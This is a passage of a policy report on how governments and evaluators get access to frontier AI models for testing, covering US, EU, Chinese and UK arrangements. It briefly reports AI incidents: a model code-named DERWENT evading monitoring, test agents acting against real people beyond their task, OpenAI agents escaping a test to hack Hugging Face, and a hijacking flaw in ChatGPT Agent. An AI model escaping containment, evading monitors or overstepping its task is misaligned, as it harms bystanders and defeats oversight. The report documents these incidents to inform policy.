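### Company documents and staff

Some of the most useful evidence comes from the developer's records and staff rather than from the model itself. Training records can show whether the developer filtered out material on hacking, and internal test reports can show whether its staff got stronger results from the model than the evaluator did. Its engineers can explain whether a poor result came from the model or from the wrong settings. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit testing group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This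 gave some reassurance, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

A company may know a lot about its model's abilities before outsiders do. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. An evaluator who read the tests behind the announcement would know which abilities to examine first.

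Documents cover only what the company chose to test and write down. They can expose training methods that competitors would like to copy, and an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

### Time, versions and publication

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they follow the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the term more precise.

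| Proposed level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including versions without refusals or filters; visible reasoning | Outline of training data; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Adds internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
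| AL3 | Adds activations and full access to filters | Adds full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

They argue that companies could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. This is plausible for the individual elements, since companies have given some testers fine-tuning, log-probabilities and details of their safeguards. It's less certain for the whole package, because testers have often received far less time than even AL1 requires. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI spent two weeks working on the tools around a single model, so a one-week test can't include preparation of that kind. A week also allows at most three GPT-6 Astra runs of median length on Zero Energy, unless the evaluator runs several at once.

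When testing starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Testing that begins after release can't prevent early harm, and testing that begins just before release may come too late if staff have already used the model for months. The 30-day window in the US scheme, for example, is tied to release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If the evaluator's agreement covers only models the company intends to sell, someone inside the company or an intruder could carry out an attack with the help of a more capable internal system that no outsider has tested.

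Starting early creates another problem, because the developer may keep changing the model. The two sets of Mythos Preview results show how much two versions can differ. An evaluator who tests an early version should know which version it was and repeat the most important tests on the final one. Otherwise the developer could cite a reassuring result from a version it has since changed.

Publication terms determine who can use the findings. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results without naming models or companies, and AISI withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. AISI's later cyber reports name models, but in the December monitoring tests it identified one model only by the code name DERWENT and did not disclose the developer. DERWENT escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of the runs counted, but customers can't tell which product to avoid. There are good reasons to keep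 attack methods secret. It is harder to justify letting a developer veto publication of the result itself, since the public would then see mainly the results that companies were happy to share.

### Secure ways of giving access

Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use for inspections. A developer can give evaluators temporary accounts that show only what they need, keep a record of everything they open, and let them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for leaks. These measures require staff time but no new technology.

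Newer methods could let an evaluator test a model without seeing the developer's secrets. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run the evaluator's test on the developer's model while hiding each side's material from the other. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model or data without revealing either. However, enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and both methods need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models.

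Evaluators have to protect outsiders as well as the developer's secrets. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. The institute had connected the agents to the internet because a real attacker would have access to it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It had resumed most of its testing by the start of October. Tighter controls make such tests safer but less realistic, since a model that fails without the internet might still succeed for an attacker who has it.

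## Voluntary testing by governments

Most government testing of frontier models in Britain and the United States depends on the developer's consent. The developer and a government institute sign an agreement, often called a memorandum of understanding, on what the testers may use, how they will keep it secure and what they may publish. Days or weeks before a release, the developer gives the testers a version of the new model. They run their evaluations and send the developer their findings, often with suggested fixes. The developer decides what to change and can release the model even if the findings alarm the testers. It also does not have to submit its next model for testing.

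Companies agree to this testing partly because they benefit from it. OpenAI, which was not legally required to allow the testing, described in September 2025 how the American centre, then called CAISI, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of learning of them.

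### From Bletchley to signed agreements

Voluntary testing by governments goes back to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, a group of governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, backed a short statement on safety testing. They agreed that governments as well as companies should help test the next generation of models before and after release, especially for risks to national security. The statement had no legal force and did not specify how early a company should hand over a model or how much of it the testers should see.

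Companies and officials soon disagreed about what the promise meant. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given AISI a model to test before release. Written agreements later expanded access. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. Late that year, the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 the British government signed broader memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, covering the use of AI in public services as well as work on security.

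In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with two agreements from 2024, these brought the number of participating developers to five. Neither year's announcement included Meta. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

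Outsiders know little about the detailed terms of the centre's testing agreements, and they may now know even less. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask why the centre had reportedly removed documentation about the agreements.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In its order of 2 June 2026, the Trump administration tried to turn separate agreements into a standing procedure, at least for models that are good at hacking. It begins with the classified benchmark and the NSA director's decision on which models pass it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that officials expected companies to come forward voluntarily.

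If the model qualifies, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days of early access, subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk. The developer and the government also jointly choose the "other trusted partners" who get the model next. The order does not define that term (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026), but the stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

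That purpose explains the odd timing. Another part of the order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Agencies are also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government gets access to a model first, then selected defenders, then everyone else, including attackers. Because officials do not have to reach a verdict on the model before the developer can release it, the scheme is closer to a head start for defenders than to a safety inspection.

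Suppose a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners on 1 December and to the public on 15 December. If it gives government testers the full 30 days, they can start on 1 November, 44 days before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over the model on 26 November, five days before the partner release, would still be taking part.

The last step is a clause that rules out mandatory licensing by the government. It applies only to the section on frontier models. Elsewhere, the order preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that thought officials had mishandled its model, or had favoured a rival in choosing partners, would need other legal grounds to sue.

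### The May draft and the August framework

Trump had postponed the signing from May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The May draft gave the government 90 days with each model instead of 30.

Accounts differ on whether the draft would also have made the review mandatory. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* compares the two versions. It does not describe the draft as mandatory, and it says the shorter period appears to be the most significant change. That would be an odd change to single out if the final version had also made a mandatory review voluntary, so the draft review was probably voluntary too, though the evidence is weak.

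The cut from 90 days to 30 still matters to testers. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, barely more than the minimum of 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues propose for low-risk models and minor updates. Ninety days contain about 64, enough to find a problem, wait for the developer to fix it and test again. But three months is a long time for a developer to hold back a product while competitors release theirs.

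The agencies finalised the voluntary framework on 3 August, the Monday after their 60-day deadline. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISSI has a role in the framework alongside the NSA, which works on the benchmark. The benchmark and the passing score remain secret. The order does not require officials to name the developers that take part or the models they designate, so customers cannot be sure of finding out whether a product went through the process.

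The order also left the framework to settle much of what a developer would want to know. In June, Latham & Watkins listed as unsettled the limits on government access to weights and other proprietary information, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice of partners could affect competition beyond the AI industry, because a security company that gets a powerful model can start finding flaws and selling fixes weeks before its rivals.

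### What six companies promised in September

By September 2026, several developers had admitted that their models had got into outside computer systems during tests. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the government, did not sign.

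The document consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its "four layers" of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
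2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer is the closest the companies came to promising outside testing, but it does not give government evaluators access. A company could meet it by hiring a private firm. The evaluator's task also differs from AISI's or CAISI's, because it covers the company's controls and not necessarily what the model can do. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which draws on a White House statement, gives the same account of the four layers.

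The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises, according to ABC News.

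Some supporters of light regulation favour this approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" by the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Better self-regulation could well prevent accidents, but it adds little to what a government knows unless the company also agrees to show officials the results.

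### The request to test in America first

A third party can easily interrupt a voluntary arrangement. The same month, the White House asked developers to let American agencies finish with new models before AISI saw them. It reversed the request in October, and the interruption lasted 17 days.

One argument for testing in sequence is security. Testers often use versions without safeguards, and each additional institution that holds one is another place it could leak from. American agencies might also want to patch their own systems before anyone abroad learns what a model can break into. But the second tester loses a lot of time. In the example above, AISI could have started alongside the Americans on 1 November. If it had to wait until they finished on 1 December, it would have had 14 days before the public release, which is no more than it once spent preparing the tools for a single model.

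The request was also a strange way to treat a partner, since the two institutes had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as recently as July. Khanna quotes their finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it" from attempting to develop attacks. They needed no one's permission for that work because Moonshot had released the weights. To test an American model that customers can use only through the developer's servers, AISI needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer has to consider what the US government wants.

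Defenders of the voluntary model can cite the reversal, since Britain recovered its access without a treaty or a lawsuit and no lasting harm from the gap has come to light. But 17 days can cover a model's whole pre-release period, as it would have with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reversal also gave Britain no right to future access. The White House made its request to private companies, which were free to refuse but had good reasons to comply, and AISI had no legal claim against them or the American government. A statutory right to test might have strengthened Britain's position, at the risk of exposing a developer to conflicting demands from two governments.

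### Who the American testers answer to

A voluntary testing institute relies mostly on its reputation, because developers must trust it with secrets and the public must believe that it reports what it finds. Events in 2026 strained both developers' and the public's trust in CAISSI.

The centre lost two directors in four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left four days after he started in April. Khanna writes that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, took over as acting director.

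On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the centre had been told to stop publishing ("White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow"). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report as describing an instruction to pause public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, which is narrower than a permanent ban. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded on 26 June by asking two White House officials to let the centre's research appear "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

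The centre still published some assessments. Besides the one of Kimi K3 in July, its website lists one of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the Journal's report. Both are Chinese models with public weights. The pause may therefore have mainly affected findings about American models, although the Associated Press still wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Khanna cites a report that the assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, even though the administration had instructed the centre in its AI Action Plan to study this subject and, as appropriate, publish on it.

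The Associated Press story, which ABC News carried on 8 November, added that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. A month earlier, Reuters had relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

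Critics fear that political staff could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. A better-funded centre could run more and better tests while the public saw fewer of the results.

The informal reporting was less of a break than it seemed in November. According to the report that Reuters relayed, the Commerce Secretary had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross, around April, to co-manage the centre. If so, they were helping to run it when it was told in June to pause publication, and its formal place in the Commerce Department had not protected it. A rule about publication would protect it, but in August the department removed the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. According to a letter of complaint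 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new text drops commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. The policy applies to the department's agencies generally, and the letter is mainly about the census and economic statistics.

None of this proves that anyone has changed a CAISI result, but outsiders could not tell if someone had. A British or European regulator that might otherwise rely on an American test has to ask who approved the summary, and a developer has to wonder whether politicians will see the confidential material it provides.

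### The case for testing by consent

Speed is the most obvious advantage of voluntary testing. The American agencies had a framework 62 days after Trump signed the order. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until two years after the Act entered into force in August 2024. An agreement is also easier to revise than a statute, for example when testers discover they need the model's visible reasoning as well as its answers.

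Supporters also argue that people speak more freely when they are not facing a regulator. An engineer who worries that an admission will lead to a fine has reason to route every answer through a lawyer, but in a voluntary test can tell the evaluators which safeguard nearly failed and where to look next. This is plausible, and the quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is the kind of result that candour should produce. But candour depends on what the government may later do with the information, and the executive order is not always clear about this. Latham & Watkins notes that the order does not specify whether material sent to the cybersecurity clearinghouse could become public under freedom of information law or serve as evidence in a future enforcement case. Without protection against such uses, companies could be as guarded in a voluntary scheme as in a compulsory one.

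Cooperation also combines government testers' classified knowledge with what the company's engineers know about getting the best performance out of their model. Few people can do this work, and passing a law would not create more experts. The American government has already struggled to recruit them. Its Tech Force, a programme to bring technical staff into federal agencies, had hired only 10 people by the time of the order, according to Washington Technology. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer values the tests.

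Voluntary testing also lets governments examine models made by foreign companies they cannot compel. AISI has tested American models for years without any power over the companies that make them. If Britain had waited until it had that power, it would have learned much less about the models its citizens already use. However, this advantage depends on friendly relations. Ropes & Gray warns that a developer outside the United States may get into trouble at home if it submits a model to an American signals intelligence agency. The Chinese models that CAISI has assessed recently were available to download, so it could test them without the developers' cooperation.

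### Refusal, late access and pressure

A developer that has something to hide can decline voluntary testing. The companies that volunteer may therefore be the more careful ones, in which case their good results are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The usual reply is that only a few companies work at the frontier and most of the leading American ones have signed agreements. That answers the objection for now, but it does not cover a new company that catches up quickly, or an existing partner that submits its ordinary models and withholds the one it has doubts about.

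Late access is a more common problem than refusal. A company can keep its promise to share a model before release by sharing it only a few days ahead. Testers can complain, but if they do so publicly, they may get even less time with the next model. Better agreements could set a minimum testing period and require the company to share internal test results at the start. Some companies would probably accept these terms, since their competitors would have to follow them too. But competitive pressure would remain, because a leading developer that skipped a 30-day wait would gain a month on the others.

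Some companies that volunteer for government testing want the law to require it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. This would suit Microsoft, because a large company can absorb the cost of a compulsory test more easily than a small one. Still, Microsoft has had a testing agreement since May, and its view that testing should not depend on companies' willingness deserves some weight because it comes from a participant.

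The opposite worry is that the scheme is not truly voluntary. Ropes & Gray argues that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become "de facto standards of care". In an American negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. If a model causes damage and its developer was the only major company to skip the government's test, the victim's lawyers will use that as evidence of carelessness. The government can also put pressure on developers because it is a large customer and has a say in who becomes a trusted partner.

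Informal pressure gets reluctant companies to take part, so people who think the tests are necessary may not mind it. But it works equally well for other purposes. The White House needed no new power to interfere with Britain's access to the models in September. A company can read a legal order, check which statute it rests on and challenge it in court, but it can do none of this with a request from the White House, and the public may never find out that officials asked.

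## Legal powers to demand access

A legal power of access lets officials compel a developer to open its model to them. A legislature that creates such a power must decide which developers it covers, when in a model's life it applies, how much developers must show, and what happens if they refuse. The EU's law applies mainly to models already on its market. China makes companies submit test results and documents before they offer a service to the public. Britain has no such power yet, but its government is seeking one over developers whose models matter to essential services such as electricity.

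### The European Union's two powers

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of any general-purpose model for the technical documentation that the Act already requires, and for any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which could settle the matter without a formal demand.

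Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

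The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets a customer's software send queries to a model. The wording clearly covers queries and source code, but it does not mention weights, fine-tuning or activations. The Commission could argue that these count as "further appropriate technical means", a developer could reply that handing over weights goes beyond what a test needs, and a court may eventually have to decide.

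A company that refuses access faces the Act's usual maximum fine for general-purpose models. The limit is 3 percent of worldwide turnover for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

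These powers apply to companies anywhere in the world that put a model on the EU market. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use, or has released it only in America, could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to test it. AISI has often had access to models, with developers' consent, earlier than the Commission could confidently demand it.

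It is unclear whether the Commission has used either power since enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Act does not require it to announce a request or an evaluation, and a structured dialogue can continue in private for months. A compulsory test was unlikely in the first few months because the AI Office would normally ask for documents first and its evaluation unit was small. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

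### China's assessment before launch

China's main rules on access are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". These are services that could influence what many people think or do, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots.

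The company carries out the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. It then sends documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, including the assessment report, the rules its staff used to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Officials can also try out the model. If the provincial and national offices accept the filing, the service goes on a public list and can launch. A company that builds an app on another company's approved model goes through a simpler registration.

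A 2024 technical standard sets out what the assessment measures. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks, ranging from discrimination and privacy breaches to content that undermines the political system.

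A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. A pass rate is a reasonable measure of how often a chatbot produces text that the authorities object to, but it would be a poor measure of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, since even one success in ten attempts would be alarming.

Officials can also inspect a service after launch, and the company must explain the source and amount of its training data and how its algorithms work, and give the inspectors technical help. Penalties come mainly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and officials can order a company that refuses to correct a problem to suspend its service. Because a company covered by the rule cannot lawfully launch until it has completed the filing, the procedure works much like a licence. But the procedure does not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only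 abroad, a gap similar to the one in Europe's rules.

### Britain's amendment to a cybersecurity bill

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) described Britain's approach to AI as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than America's. The government moved a little closer to the EU's approach in October 2026, when the minister for AI told Parliament that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said the government would consider how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services.

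The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith describes the powers as very broad. The government could inspect companies and test their systems. It could also require developers anywhere in the world to run their own tests, and punish those that did not comply.

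A developer would come within the bill's scope as a "critical supplier". The bill the government introduced in November 2025 defined this as a company that supplies an essential service directly and whose failure could disrupt that service badly enough to harm the economy or daily life. Suppose an electricity company uses a model to decide which faults to repair first. If an attack on the model's developer could leave a city without power, the regulator could designate the developer as a critical supplier. Smith says a developer could also come within scope if the electricity company had built its system on a model with public weights. The developer might then have no contract with the electricity company and might not know it was using the model.

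For serious breaches, the original bill set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The government plans to consult the industry and fill in further details of the AI measures through secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is therefore fair. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, and she expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it.

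The amendment would probably help more with investigations after an incident than with testing before release, because no power station or hospital is using an unreleased model yet. The developer might already be a critical supplier through an older model, but the secondary legislation would have to specify whether inspectors could then demand access to the new one.

By late November the bill had almost finished going through Parliament. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), which still described the bill as proposed legislation four days later.

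### The Commons committee's case against relying on goodwill

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, while the bill was still before Parliament. The committee had first questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as it explained in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

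The committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access second among ten gaps. It praises AISI's work but points out that a company that cooperates by choice can still withhold a new model until its release, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when AISI disputes its view that a model is safe. A right to test would solve only the access problem. The committee also thinks that the government, which is answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. At present a company can make that decision for the public by declining a test.

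The committee recommends a combination of measures:

- laws and regulations aimed at known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches;
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm;
- an international convention on AI safety.

It asks the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. It also calls for protecting and strengthening the voluntary cooperation that AISI relies on, so it treats legal powers as an addition to this cooperation rather than a replacement. Ministers worry that the new powers would damage it.

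### Does the state need the information?

The argument for legally requiring developers to give the government access depends on four claims: testing gives the government information it needs, developers may withhold that information, a law would make them provide it, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

There is good evidence that testing models before release produces useful information. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Early test results would give defenders more time to prepare for attacks, and the need for this is becoming more urgent. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

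Microsoft gives another reason to test the most advanced models in particular, which is that their capabilities may be new and their risks poorly understood. This supports compulsory tests for a small number of models, but not China's practice of testing every chatbot.

A statute would also have to specify what officials were looking for. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Officials can set a fairly clear test of whether a model can break into a computer network, but it is harder to design one that would show whether people could lose control of the model. AISI wrote to Burnham in November that AI might outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, but called this "highly uncertain". A power of access would let officials study that risk, though a company could reasonably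 object to a large fine that depended on such an uncertain test.

### Do developers withhold models?

Some developers have not given governments access to their models, though their reasons are not always clear. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that Britain's AI Safety Institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused, because refusing broke the agreement made at the Bletchley summit.

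The problem returned in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House asked that month to have models tested in America first, so the companies were not necessarily hiding bad results, but AISI still did not get to see the models.

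Developers can also hand over a model while restricting what outsiders learn about it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. There may have been good security reasons, but neither Parliament nor the public can check that without a right to the full text.

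Some of the most important events happen before a developer has a finished model to submit. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to Narayan, the chair of the science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after this incident. Neither a promise to share finished models nor a law that applied only to finished models would have covered these agents during the test.

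AISI has nevertheless tested most of the leading models without any legal power, and it regained its access in October. Companies have rarely refused, but a regulator most needs a legal power when one does, particularly if it refuses because of what the test might find.

### Would a British law secure access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty and said no country could pass such a law alone. In his view, rules with nobody to regulate are as bad as players with no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he also said making the risks go away was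 "not as easy" as passing a law.

Reynolds's own government is seeking power to test AI systems through the cybersecurity bill. This is compatible with his earlier warning if ministers intend to use the bill only for models that essential services already rely on. If the secondary legislation extended to unreleased models, he would be defending much the same kind of power he had warned against.

A single country can pass such a law. China has required assessments before launch since 2023. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which is how countries regulate imported cars and medicines. Reynolds has a stronger point about bargaining power. The business committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.

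A developer will normally obey a British law if it would lose more by leaving the British market than by complying. Suppose it makes £300 million a year in profit from British customers, and the tests cost it £5 million in staff time and delay. It then has little reason to leave. But if the American government threatened to cancel contracts worth more than £300 million because the company had shown its model to Britain first, the company could lose more by complying. Britain therefore has to consider how both the industry and the American government would react.

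The company could also stay in Britain and do no more than the law required. AISI currently receives some models days or weeks before their release anywhere in the world. If a British law gave AISI the right to test a model before its *British* launch, a developer could release the model in America first and let AISI see it afterwards. AISI would have a firmer right to access but might get the model later than it does now. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear losing early access to American tools in this way if Britain creates a new regulator. That would be a serious loss because, according to Taylor (2026) in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI keeps Britain in touch with the countries that build the most powerful systems.

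If a developer has made a model's weights public, a British fine could not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. A Chinese developer might also have no British business to lose.

Countries with similar rules would have more influence together, because a developer can give up one medium-sized market more easily than several. The EU is already an example. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use the position to promote global guardrails. It adds that Britain would need the support of the United States and China, which least need British help to test their own companies' models.

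Until then, Britain's safest option is probably a fairly narrow law that leaves the existing agreements in place. It could give officials the right to test any model on sale in Britain and to investigate it after a serious incident, while developers continued to share unreleased models voluntarily. This would not guarantee AISI the early access the committee wants, but it would give companies less reason than a broader law to withdraw the access they already allow.

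### Evidence on delayed releases

Smith supports the warning about lost access with figures from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Its researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared availability in the EU and Britain with that in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

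Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, or about 41 and 26 cases. Together these come close to the study's total of 68, so the researchers apparently counted a model twice if companies held it back from both markets. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. These causes are hard to judge from public sources, because companies do not always explain a delay and may blame a regulator for one made for commercial reasons.

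Powers of access almost certainly did not cause these delays. Britain had no such power during the period, and the EU could not enforce its own until after the data ended. The main regulatory cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the researchers thought EU regulators enforced them more aggressively and were slower to explain how they applied to language models. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) draws the same distinction.

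The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during the last ten months of the study, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the rules, or companies' worries about the Act, had delayed any models. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late or missing in either market.

The figures also provide little information about the models that matter most to this debate. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The EU once waited 71 days for the web version of such a model, Claude 3 Opus, although software developers there could use it immediately. Meta held back the largest share of its releases, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in Britain.

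The study gives Reynolds some indirect support because it shows that companies hold products back when they are unsure what a law requires. A vague access law could have the same effect. Delays became less common over time, possibly because regulators had clarified the rules, so Parliament could reduce the risk by defining precisely what a developer must provide and when. The researchers also thought that American national security policy might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos.

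### Leaks and misuse by the state

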